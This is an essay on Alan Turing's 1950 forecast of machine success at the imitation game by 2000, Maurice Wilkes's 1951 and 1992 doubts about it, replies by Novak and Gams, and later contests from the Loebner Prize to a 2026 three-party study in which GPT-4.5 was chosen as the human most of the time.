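# Maurice Wilkes's 1992 doubts about Turing's forecast of machine intelligence by 2000

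## What did Turing forecast, and how did Wilkes first respond?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing forecast that by about the year 2000 a computer could hold a typed conversation well enough for a questioner to take it, fairly often, for a human being. Turing died in 1954, but Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first working computers, lived to see 2000. In August 1992 he assessed the forecast in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in an article called "Artificial Intelligence as the Year 2000 Approaches". He had already written about Turing's proposal in a London weekly in August 1951, less than a year after Turing published it, and had declined to say whether a machine would ever pass for human in conversation.

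### The imitation game

Turing made his forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He opened with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He thought it would be absurd to settle the question by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think", because that would amount to taking an opinion poll.

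The game starts with a man and a woman, who sit apart from an interrogator. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, questions them by teleprinter (a typewriter on a telegraph line) and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. The woman tries to help the interrogator, though she can't do much, since the man can type "I am the woman" too. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, and Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players in all. In the version that most later writers took up, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which.

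The machine is allowed to lie. In one of Turing's examples, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and replies 105621, which is 100 too small and the kind of mistake a person makes. Turing allowed only digital computers to play, meaning machines that work in separate steps on numbers with a fixed number of digits. He did not consider this much of a restriction, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other machine that moves in separate steps, given the right program. The question is therefore whether someone can write that program.

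Turing offered the game as a criterion of thinking, not a definition of it. In his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still lose, only because its conversation was so unlike a person's.

### The forecast

Turing expected the computers to have a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup>. He gave no unit, but earlier in the paper he defined storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states a machine can be in. The computer then running at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup> possible states and therefore a capacity of about 165,000. This definition measures capacity in binary digits, so Turing meant a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester machine. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of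 Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) gives 128 megabytes, the nearest power of two, and adds that personal computers with that much main memory became common around the end of the millennium. This supports Turing's expectation that machines of that size would exist, but does not show that he was right to expect that size to be enough.

Turing wrote that after five minutes of questioning, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the players correctly. The interrogator has to name one of two players as the machine, so a wrong answer means taking the machine for the person. The machine therefore has to win at least 30 per cent of the time, and *What Next?* (1999) gives the same target.

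An interrogator who could not tell the machine's typing from a person's could only guess, so *p* would be 0.50. It would be 1 if the machine never fooled anyone. Turing's 0.70 is three-fifths of the way from 1 to 0.50.

People often reverse Turing's figure. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) says Turing expected a computer to pass with a probability of more than 70 per cent. Copeland had already pointed out the same mistake in other publications, including a paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his notes to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion in which Turing took part. The reversal makes the forecast much stronger than the one Turing made. A machine that fooled the interrogator 70 per cent of the time would push *p* down to 0.30, far below the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin, which would mean that interrogators found the machine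 more convincingly human than the human.

Some of Turing's wording makes the forecast easier to satisfy than it sounds. He said it would be *possible* to program such computers, so the forecast could be true even if nobody had done it. He asked for average interrogators, and in the 1952 discussion he added that they should not be experts on machines. He did not say how many interrogators there should be, as Gonçalves notes, so anyone who runs the game has to decide what counts as a fair sample.

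Turing also believed that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of "machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves takes this to be the real content of the forecast and treats the 30 per cent as a round-number way of describing life in such a culture. He reads the game as a thought experiment and thinks people who stage it literally have missed the irony. His reading has some support, since Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda more than philosophy, and remembered Turing reading bits of it aloud with a giggle. But Turing also wrote, towards the end of the paper, that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described", so it is fair to hold him to the figures.

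### Two later versions

Turing returned to the forecast twice on BBC radio, and the two versions pull in opposite directions.

In a talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing called it "probable" that at the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. He gave no percentage or time limit. Taken at face value, this forecast is bolder than the 1950 sentence, because guessing is not extremely difficult for an interrogator who is right seven times in ten.

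But Turing conceded a good deal in the same talk. He compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to put on it. The paper stood for storage, and he guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. He also admitted that there was very little research on what the program should contain. He was inclined to believe that someone would find the program and that the process would be a lot like teaching, but he told listeners that there was plenty of room for other opinions.

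Turing gave his cautious forecast in the discussion that the BBC broadcast in January 1952. He described a slightly different test, in which a jury questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine, and the machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury. The mathematician Max Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," which meant 2052 or later.

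Grosz (2012), in *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, thinks Turing had not changed his mind by 1952. She reads the 1950 forecast as being about partial success at a simpler, five-minute test, and the 1952 remark about a hundred years as being about the full game. Copeland likewise takes the 1952 remark to concern a more substantial kind of success. They may well be right, but Newman had asked when a machine would stand *any* chance, and winning three games in ten is already some chance. Turing also hadn't barred any questions in 1950, when his examples included sonnets, sums and chess. He may have had a longer and harder contest in mind in 1952, or he may have grown more careful. Only the 1950 sentence has numbers in it, so that is the one to check.

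### Wilkes in the *Spectator*

Wilkes (1913–2010) ran the Mathematical Laboratory at Cambridge University from 1945 and designed EDSAC, the Electronic Delay Storage Automatic Calculator, there. It began running in May 1949. In 1967 he won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and the citation named EDSAC first. His opinion on what computers might one day do carried weight because he knew in detail what they already did. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, judges his project probably the most successful of the three in Britain at the time. Several university departments were using EDSAC on problems from the orbits of minor planets to X-ray crystallography, and they had a library of about 150 ready-made routines, roughly three times as many as Manchester had. Wilkes gave the last talk in the radio series in which Turing had also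 spoken. He discussed scientific uses and programmers' mistakes, and closed by observing that nobody had yet programmed a machine to play bridge.

Wilkes's article, *Can Machines Think?* (1951), appeared two months later, on 10 August. It began with the headlines about electronic brains and the people he had met who were disappointed to learn how a machine did its trick. Like Turing, whom he credited by name, Wilkes then replaced the question with a less vague one. His version of the game has only two parties, an examiner and a machine that tries to pass for a man over a teleprinter. It leaves out the human rival and Turing's figures of 70 per cent, five minutes and fifty years. Wilkes wrote that no existing machine was "in the least capable of practising a deception of this kind", and went on to ask whether that would always be so.

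Wilkes based his answer on how the machines work. A computer of the time could do only a few basic operations, such as adding and subtracting, one after another. But if the set of operations is logically complete, a program can make the machine do anything that a purpose-built machine could do, and any complexity is in the program. This is Turing's point about universality, and Wilkes drew the same conclusion from it, that one should ask whether someone could program the machine to do a job, rather than whether someone could design a new machine for it. He granted that the existing computers were meant for arithmetic and not for the logical operations needed to imitate a person, but he did not think this mattered fundamentally.

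Two features interested him more. A program can make its next step depend on the results so far, which even some commercial accounting machines could do when they treated credit and debit balances differently. A program can also alter itself. Wilkes's example converts pence into pounds, shillings and pence, at 240 pence to the pound and 12 to the shilling. The program subtracts 240 repeatedly until another subtraction would go below zero, and prints the number of subtractions. Then it changes the 240 in its own instructions to 12 and runs the same steps again. Given 1,000 pence, it subtracts 240 four times, leaving 40, then 12 three times, leaving 4, for an answer of £4 3s. 4d. This program changes only one number, but Wilkes reasoned that a program that can alter one instruction can alter others, and might go on until little of the original was left, with the changes depending on the data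 it received.

Wilkes said that believers start to talk about learning at this point, and he showed how easily a program can appear to learn. His example was a machine that translates Morse code by comparing each incoming character with a stored list until it finds a match. The machine works fastest if the most common letters come first, so the program counts the letters as they arrive and reorders the list to suit. After a few sentences the machine speeds up. If it then gets a message in another language, it slows down, then speeds up again as it "learns" the new frequencies. An audience might be impressed until someone explained how the program worked. If the languages alternate sentence by sentence, the method fails unless the programmer planned for that too, because the program can learn only within a situation that the programmer foresaw.

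Wilkes thought the principle could be extended a little. A program might learn noughts and crosses by trial and error, though nobody had written one yet, and with "a greater stretch of the imagination" one might learn draughts. (Arthur Samuel published his work on a draughts program that learned in 1959.) Wilkes had no interest in Nimrod, a machine then playing Nim at the Festival of Britain, because it only followed rules its builders had given it.

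He placed what he called a generalised "learning" programme beyond these, one that would let a patient operator teach the machine any subject. The operator would send a question or a piece of information, and the machine would print some symbols in reply. The operator's next message would include a mark of approval or disapproval, and the machine would keep modifying its own program to get as many approvals as possible.

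Wilkes thought writing such a program was a problem of a different order from the Morse example, and he knew of no detailed suggestions for tackling it. This was slightly unfair to Turing, who in 1950 had proposed programming something like a child's mind and educating it with rewards and punishments. But Turing had only a sketch and one experiment of his own, which he did not count as a success. Wilkes wrote that whether anyone would ever solve the problem had to remain "for the present a matter of opinion". He thought great progress would need much bigger and perhaps faster machines, though not more complicated ones, and that the eventual method of teaching them might look nothing like the way people teach each other.

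Wilkes left metaphysical and theological objections aside. He did warn that arguing a machine cannot think because it cannot know that it is thinking leads "all too rapidly to solipsism", the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing had given the same reply to this argument.

In 1951 the two men disagreed about little. Both accepted Turing's imitation game, expected the hardware to grow without becoming more intricate, and said that nobody knew how to write the program. Turing thought someone would probably write it by the end of the century, while Wilkes gave no date or odds.

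Two years later, Wilkes (1953) returned to the subject in a five-page paper in the *Proceedings of the IRE*, an American engineering journal, and reused the title *Can Machines Think?*. The paper's last page seems to be the one that also carries the opening of *Computers and Automata*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Its closing lines are gloomier than anything in the *Spectator* piece. According to them, teaching a machine as one teaches a child would take new ideas, it was hard to say whether those would come, and for the moment "progress appears to be held up".

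## What did Wilkes argue in 1992, and was the argument sound?

By August 1992 Turing's forecast had eight years left to run, and Wilkes was 79. According to his web page, he had moved to the Digital Equipment Corporation in Massachusetts in 1980 and returned to England in 1986 as a founding member of Olivetti's research laboratory in Cambridge. His article on artificial intelligence was a senior engineer's opinion piece rather than a research report, and it belonged to a series of columns he wrote called "Computing Perspectives". *A Bibliography of Publications of Sir Maurice V. Wilkes* (Beebe, 2024) lists other columns in the series on processor chips, business security, operating systems and the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage.

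Two readers, an opponent and a sympathiser, summarised Wilkes's article in print, and their accounts differed slightly. The opponent was Gordon Novak, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. In *Letter in response to M. V. Wilkes*, Novak (1992) summarised the argument as "digital computers cannot simulate the operation of the analog brain". In an analog system, quantities vary continuously, as voltages do. Novak called the argument "old, tired, and very wrong", so he had no reason to present it at its best.

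The sympathiser was Matjaž Gams of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. According to Gams's *Strong vs. Weak AI* (1995), Wilkes held that classical AI had been getting nowhere in recent years, that every existing computer system was totally unintelligent, and that, judging by observation, intelligence "may be out of reach of digital computers". Gams also had a stake in the argument, because he was attacking the idea that the right algorithm is enough for intelligence on any machine. He listed Wilkes and three Nobel prizewinners as people whose support had made that attack respectable.

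Only Novak's summary uses the word "analog", and only Gams's uses "may". Wilkes may have offered the analog brain to explain why forty years of work had produced so little, which would make both summaries fair, but that is a guess. Herb Grosch defended Wilkes in a letter to the magazine in May 1993, which Beebe lists under the title "In defense of Maurice Wilkes".

### Progress, the date and the machine

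Wilkes's argument mixes three claims that need different evidence: that artificial intelligence had made little progress, that machines would not meet Turing's forecast by 2000, and that a digital computer can never do what a brain does.

Whether Wilkes was right about progress depends largely on how broad his claim was. Novak understood him to suggest that AI had made no progress since Turing's day, and replied that anyone who thought so "simply does not know the field". Novak gave no examples of progress, and he admitted that some researchers had indulged in "excessive hype". According to Gams, Wilkes was complaining only about recent years and only about classical AI, which tried to produce intelligence from symbols and explicit rules of logic.

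That narrower complaint had decent evidence behind it. The American CYC project, which started in 1984, tried to put common sense into a computer as logical sentences. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, and his colleague R. V. Guha thought it would need at least ten million items, and by Lenat's estimate it had about a million in 1995. Lenat had also forecast that machines would begin to learn on their own once CYC was running, around 1994. Gams wrote in 1995 that this would not happen. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which relied on logic programming, produced tens of working systems, some better than commercial products at particular tasks. But ordinary personal computers and workstations were more useful and improved faster.

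If Wilkes did say there had been no progress since 1950, he was wrong. Gams himself mentions chess programs that beat most people and a program that rediscovered the proof of Gödel's theorem, a landmark of mathematical logic. *What Next?* adds the four-colour theorem, which computers helped to prove.

Gams did not count chess as intelligence, however well the program played. Turing had predicted this reaction in 1950. He wrote that people are not much impressed when told how a machine does something clever, because they think the method, whatever it is, must be "really rather base". Wilkes made a similar observation about his Morse decoder in 1951. The verdict "totally unintelligent" is therefore hard to overturn, since almost any success can be dismissed as a trick. The imitation game avoids this problem because the interrogator judges only the conversation.

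The doubt about 2000 is the easiest of the three claims to defend. In 1992 no program could sustain an open conversation as well as a person, and eight years was a short time to develop one. Neither Novak nor Gams reports that Wilkes flatly predicted the forecast would fail, but the article's title refers to the date, and Novak thought it necessary to say that missing "some estimated date" would not show that AI was impossible.

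That doubt does not depend on the analog-brain argument. Even if a digital computer could simulate a brain perfectly, Turing's forecast could fail because nobody found the right program in time. If a digital computer could not do this, the forecast could still come true, because a machine only has to win three games in ten after five minutes of typing, and it need not copy a brain to do so. The computer scientist Jim Gray treated the questions separately in *What Next?* in 1999, when he wrote that Turing's forecast for machine intelligence had been optimistic but still expected a machine to pass the test eventually.

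### From no progress to no possibility

One argument infers a limit on digital computers from the record of failure, without mentioning the brain. Gams, in *Weak Intelligence*, calls it the empirical argument and credits it to Wilkes and the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. The argument is that computers double in performance about every two years, so if they had been even slightly intelligent ten years ago, their intelligence should be obvious by now.

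A computer whose speed doubles every two years is 32 times as fast after ten years, but running a payroll program faster doesn't make the program more intelligent. The argument works only if some intelligence was already present and grows with speed. It is good evidence against the view that faster hardware alone will produce intelligence, but Turing never held that view, and Wilkes didn't hold it in 1951. Gams himself recognized that if computers can think, and the brightest minds have failed for more than thirty years to make them do it, then those minds "must have been trying in the wrong directions".

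Turing had also replied to this kind of reasoning. People have seen thousands of machines, he wrote, each useful for only one narrow purpose, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He called this scientific induction from too small a sample, and compared it to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits people saw came from the machines' very small storage. This was still a fair point in 1992, when the memory he had specified in 1950 was several years from being common in personal computers.

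The weakness of this reply is that a believer can always say the sample is too small, the machines too weak or the programs wrong. By 1992 the sample included four decades of effort by able people, which was a good reason to expect less of the next eight years but not to conclude that machine intelligence could never happen.

### Novak's case against the analog brain

Novak made two replies to the claim that digital computers cannot simulate the brain. One was that the brain is already partly digital, because neurons fire in discrete spikes. This idea is older than Turing's paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated neurons as logic gates. According to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022), their main reason was the all-or-none law, under which most neurons fire if their input reaches a threshold and otherwise don't fire at all.

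The spikes do little to settle whether the brain is digital. A spike either happens or doesn't, but it can happen at any moment, so its timing varies continuously. Novak said only that the brain was digital "in part". Turing conceded more, writing that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine", his term for a machine that jumps from one definite state to another.

Novak's better reply was that Wilkes assumed the brain can use unlimited analog accuracy. Wilkes's argument does need something like that assumption. If a brain could hold a voltage exactly, that one voltage could carry an endless string of digits, and a machine with a fixed number of digits could never copy it. But real brains hold nothing exactly. Neurons are affected by changes in body temperature during the day and in blood nutrients between meals, and people lose neurons as they age. People also stay intelligent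 when they are tired, hungry or upset, miss their morning coffee or have a few drinks. Novak concluded that evolution could not have built a brain that depended on perfect analog computation, because it would not have worked.

Wilkes wrote that a digital computer carries six digits of accuracy even in single precision, the shorter of its usual formats for numbers with fractions, while the parts of an analog machine "seldom achieve two digits of stability". A component that is steady to two decimal digits has about 100 distinguishable levels, which is about 6.6 bits (the base-two logarithm of 100). Six digits distinguish a million levels, or about 20 bits, so the computer's scale is 10,000 times as fine. If the component stands at 0.54 of its full range, the computer might store 0.537281, but the component can't hold the last four digits steady. Six digits is a conservative figure, since the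 standard single-precision format has 24 significant bits, a little over seven decimal digits, and double precision has 53 bits, nearly sixteen digits.

Wilkes could have answered that the brain averages over many neurons instead of relying on single components, but this would give it no advantage over a computer, which can represent each neuron separately and take the same average. If many neurons carry the same signal and their errors are independent, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number. So 10,000 neurons that are each accurate to one part in a hundred would together be accurate to one part in 10,000, and a hundred million would be accurate to one part in a million. Averaging also wouldn't remove the kind of drift that Novak described, since a fever or a glass of wine affects all the neurons at once.

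So the analog-brain argument fails as Novak reported it. Continuity alone does not put the brain beyond a digital computer, because the brain is too noisy to use the extra detail that continuity allows. The argument could be rescued if the brain were found to use some physical process that no digital computer can even approximate. The physicist Roger Penrose was proposing such a process at the time, and Gams described his case as interesting but unproven. The rescued argument would have to rest on new physics rather than on the brain's being analog.

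### Turing's answer

Turing had addressed the same objection in 1950, under the heading "Argument from Continuity in the Nervous System". As he described it, a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse, so one might not expect a machine that works in discrete steps to be able to mimic the nervous system. Turing agreed that discrete and continuous machines must differ, but said that the interrogator in the imitation game could not take advantage of the difference.

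His example was the differential analyser, an analog machine for solving equations that describe rates of change. Wilkes knew these machines well. Beebe lists a paper on the design of a small one that he published with J. E. Lennard-Jones and J. B. Bratt in 1939, and an encyclopaedia entry on the subject from 1976. Some differential analysers typed out their answers, so one could imagine them as players. Ask one for the value of pi, which is about 3.1416, and it gives an answer that is slightly off, and off by a different amount each time. A digital computer could not predict the exact answer. But it could choose at random from a short list, with these probabilities:

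| Answer typed | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The answers average 3.1406, and 89 per cent of them are 3.13, 3.14 or 3.15. Turing thought an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell which machine was typing. The digital computer wins by deliberately answering less accurately than it could, just as the player in Turing's addition example wins by getting the sum slightly wrong.

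Novak defended the possibility of simulating a brain by denying that the brain has any precision that a computer lacks. Turing instead allowed that exact simulation might be impossible and said that the game did not require it. His reply therefore protects the forecast even if Novak was wrong about neurons. But it covers only what comes out on the teleprinter, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks intelligence depends on what goes on inside the machine. The pi example also helps his reply because he could write down the right probabilities for pi, which nobody could do for a question about a sonnet.

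### What survives

The analog-brain argument still leaves some real difficulties, beginning with the growth of errors. Turing's example was that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Suppose that an error in a simulated brain doubles at every step. An error of one part in a hundred grows as large as the quantity itself after about seven doublings, and an error of one part in a million does so after about twenty. These numbers match the bits in Novak's comparison because each bit of accuracy allows one doubling. His four extra digits allow thirteen more steps, and even double precision allows only 53 in total.

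If errors in brains grow in this way, a digital computer could not predict for long what a particular brain would do next. But the brain could not repeat itself either. If it were a fraction of a degree warmer, it would behave differently and still be the brain of an intelligent person. Similarly, a weather model cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but it can produce believable weather. In the imitation game, a computer has to pass as a person, but not as any particular person.

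A more serious problem is that even a universal computer needs enough storage and speed for the job. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Storing one 20-bit number for each would take 1.7 trillion bits, about 1,700 times the billion bits that Turing allowed for in his forecast, and this leaves out the connections between neurons, which are far more numerous. If simulating a brain neuron by neuron had been the only way to play the imitation game, Wilkes would have been right to dismiss the year 2000, and this calculation would have been enough to show it without a theory about analog systems.

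The worst difficulty was that nobody knew what to simulate. Novak's six digits do not help if the equation is wrong, and asking people how they think does not supply the equation, as the AI researcher Donald Michie argued in 1993. In Gams's summary, people can do many things that they cannot put into words, so they cannot explain the method to a programmer. But Turing had wanted to admit machines to the game even if their builders had used a "largely experimental" method and so could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked. Neural nets, in which training on examples sets the adjustable numbers, were later machines of this kind, and they ran on digital computers.

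### Wilkes in 1951 and 1992

If Novak's summary is accurate, Wilkes's thinking had changed by 1992. In 1951 he had stressed that computers were universal, which left only the question of whether someone could write the program. By Novak's account, he argued in 1992 that the obstacle was the machine itself and that no program would help.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Turing's claim of universality covers only discrete-state machines, and both he and Wilkes could consistently say that the brain is not one. But in 1951 Wilkes had asked whether a machine could pass for a man over a teleprinter, and his 1992 argument was about simulating the brain, which is a much larger job. To pass for a man, a machine only has to give the right sort of answer, as Turing's example of the differential analyser shows. To conclude that a machine that could not simulate the brain would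 also fail the teleprinter test, Wilkes needed the premise that only a copy of the brain could hold a convincing conversation. Novak does not report any argument for that premise.

Turing had allowed that Wilkes might be right in practice. When he restricted the game to digital computers, he added that the restriction would be unsatisfactory if, contrary to his belief, they proved "unable to give a good showing in the game". The two men differed less about logic than about what they expected the trial to show. Gams has Wilkes saying only that intelligence *may* be out of reach. On that reading, Wilkes had not moved very far since 1951, when he called the matter one of opinion. After waiting four decades for the program, he had become less hopeful that anyone would write it.

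## When was Turing's forecast met?

Turing's forecast about storage came true on time, his forecast about the imitation game came true about 25 years late, and his forecast about educated opinion has not clearly come true yet. The date for the game depends on how it is scored, and the possible dates span more than thirty years.

A new home computer in 2000 usually had 64 or 128 megabytes of main memory, compared with the 125 megabytes, or a billion bits, that Turing had specified. His definition of capacity also covers the hard disk, and an ordinary ten-gigabyte disk held 80 billion bits. But the machines that eventually won the game needed far more. One of them, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each fill about 6.5 trillion bits, some 6,500 times what Turing had specified.

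### The contests of 1991 and 2000

The first public contest based on the game took place nine months before Wilkes's article appeared. Hugh Loebner had founded an annual prize for the most humanlike program, and six programs competed for it at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, described the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

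The prize committee thought that no program had the slightest chance at Turing's original game, so it changed the rules. Each program or hidden person would talk about a single topic, and the judges had to converse naturally, "without trickery or guile". Computer faults cut the number of hidden people from four to two, and the delay shortened each conversation from fifteen minutes to about seven. The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computers. Each judge ranked the eight players from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

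On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. But five of the ten judges classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Three classed one of the people as a machine, at least one of them because they believed no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

Weintraub's program fooled five judges in ten, more than Turing's three in ten, and Weintraub took out an advertisement calling it the first to pass the test. Shieber gave a less flattering explanation. Many of the programs used tricks from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum had written in 1965 and which picks out key words and repeats the user's sentences with "you" and "I" exchanged. Such programs often produce nonsense, but this counted in favour of Weintraub's program because his chosen topic was "whimsical conversation". When Shieber asked how to unmask it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether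 the program repeated it later, but the rules forbade this.

The program also looks weaker by the rankings than by the line. Only three of the five judges it fooled ranked it above either of the real people. If no other judge did, it won between three and six of its 20 comparisons with a person, or at most 30 per cent. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a program for a person eight times out of 60.

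Weintraub's program won again in December 1992. Shieber thought the prize was a mistake, because a prize helps only when its goal is clear and just out of reach. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Somebody with springs on his shoes would win the first year, everyone would build bigger springs for the next, and after 25 years the committee would announce that flight had made no progress. Shieber considered a direct attempt to pass a valid version of the test "out of the question for a long time", so he shared Wilkes's doubt about the date. But he thought AI was making real progress that no such contest could detect.

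In 2000, Turing's target year, the contest took place at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, with six programs and four people. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Turing had expected 70 per cent at most. One question that worked well against the programs was what the letter M looks like upside down. The philosopher James Moor, who coordinated the event, said it would be "a long, long time" before any program fooled someone after five minutes, and judged Turing's forecast unfulfilled.

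The contest tested only the programs entered, while Turing had said that a good enough program would be possible. Most AI researchers stayed away, as Shieber had noticed in 1991. But nobody presented a better program, and 91 percent is far above Turing's 70 percent, so Wilkes was right to doubt the year 2000.

### Eugene Goostman

The best-known claim of success followed a contest at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. A program called Eugene Goostman, from a team led by Vladimir Veselov, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age helped excuse gaps in its knowledge. Each of 30 judges held five five-minute rounds, typing to a program and a person side by side on any topic. Ten judges failed to identify Goostman as the program. The organisers declared in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a machine had passed Turing's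 test for the first time.

The margin was thin, since the program would have scored 27 per cent if it had fooled eight judges instead of ten. The event's blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* gives its earlier scores as 25 per cent in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012, so it had been close to Turing's figure for six years.

In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected that Turing never made 30 per cent a pass mark and that the figure was only his guess about the year 2000. To pass, a machine would have to mislead the interrogator as often as a man does when he plays against a woman. Shanahan is right about the test, but his objection does not apply to the forecast, for which 30 per cent is the right figure.

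His other objections are stronger. In 1972 a program called PARRY, which imitated a mentally ill patient, fooled 48 per cent of the psychiatrists who judged it, so a score above 30 per cent was not new. Goostman's age and nationality also gave judges a reason to excuse its limited conversation. Shieber had made the same complaint about Weintraub's whimsy and traced the trick back to PARRY, whose irrelevant answers looked like symptoms. Turing allowed the machine to lie, so a false identity breaks no rule, but a judge may then attribute a bad answer to the character instead of the machine.

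The scoring is the bigger problem. The judges knew that each pair contained one person and one machine, but they could still mark both as human, or mark either as "unsure". In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), the organisers, Warwick and Shah, count "unsure" as a point for the machine. During the 2014 tests a technical fault left one program, Cleverbot, silent, and the judge marked it "unsure" after typing for five minutes without a reply. Warwick and Shah admit that under their rule a computer could pass Turing's test while switched off. They think this shows how little a pass means, and it is also a reason to make judges choose which of the pair is human.

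### Labelling one partner and choosing between two

When a judge labels partners one at a time, the machine's score depends on how readily the judge calls any partner human. That tendency doesn't affect the score when the judge must pick the human out of a pair, which is the arrangement Turing's 70 per cent refers to. Scores from one arrangement can be converted to the other with simple arithmetic.

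Let *h* be the share of real people whom judges call human, and *m* the share of machines that they call human. Now make the judges choose between a person and a machine, and suppose that they go by their labels and toss a coin whenever both labels are the same. Their chance of being right is then

*p* = 0.5 + (*h* − *m*)/2.

For *p* to be 0.70, *h* must exceed *m* by 0.40. If judges call real people human 70 per cent of the time, a machine meets Turing's forecast when they call it human 30 per cent of the time. If they recognise every real person, they must call the machine human 60 per cent of the time.

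Results from a test of spoken conversation, *Human or Machine?* (2026), show how much this matters. In English, listeners took the best artificial voice for human 37.8 per cent of the time and real speakers 86.7 per cent, which gives a *p* of 0.74. In Chinese the figures were 36.6 and 70.0 per cent, which gives 0.67. The two voices had almost the same score, but only the Chinese one falls inside Turing's limit, because listeners were less sure of real Chinese speakers. (Turing's game uses typing, so neither result counts towards the forecast.)

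The same correction applies to Goostman. In at least one of its ten successes, the judge marked both partners as human. If all ten judges had done so, and the other twenty had been right about both partners, deciding the ten ties by coin toss would have given Goostman about five wins in 30, or 17 per cent.

A 2023 game called *Human or Not?* fares better under the correction. Over 1.5 million people each chatted for two minutes with a partner that was either a person or a large language model (a neural net that learns to write from huge quantities of text). *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a machine. The overall figure is the one to compare with Turing's 70 per cent, provided that players were paired with people and machines about equally often. It is slightly lower than Turing's, though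 the players had only two minutes.

Real judges may do better than a coin toss, because they can compare the two partners' answers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed for human in 54 per cent of conversations in which the judge had only one partner. It did much worse when it had to compete with a person. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes ten such games over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, and judges correctly identified the model in nine. The instructions to the model differed between the experiments, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

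### The result that fits Turing's words

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the game in a form close to the one in Turing's forecast. They deposited their data in April 2025 and published the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a year later (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator typed to a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Interrogators could not answer "unsure" or call both human. After exclusions, the study had 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

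Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game and recent news. Others also received a persona, which told them to write as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose each machine as the human.

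| Machine | Won against students | Won against Prolific users | Won overall | Interrogators right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | 27 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 44 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | 64 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 77 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | 79 |

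GPT-4.5 with the persona far exceeded Turing's threshold. Interrogators chose it over the real person almost three times in four, so they did worse than chance. Jones and Bergen set a harder standard than Turing's forecast, since they count a machine as passing only if interrogators cannot beat chance. The models needed the persona to meet that standard but not, overall, to meet Turing's limit of 70 per cent correct identifications. Without it, though, neither model reached 30 per cent against the students.

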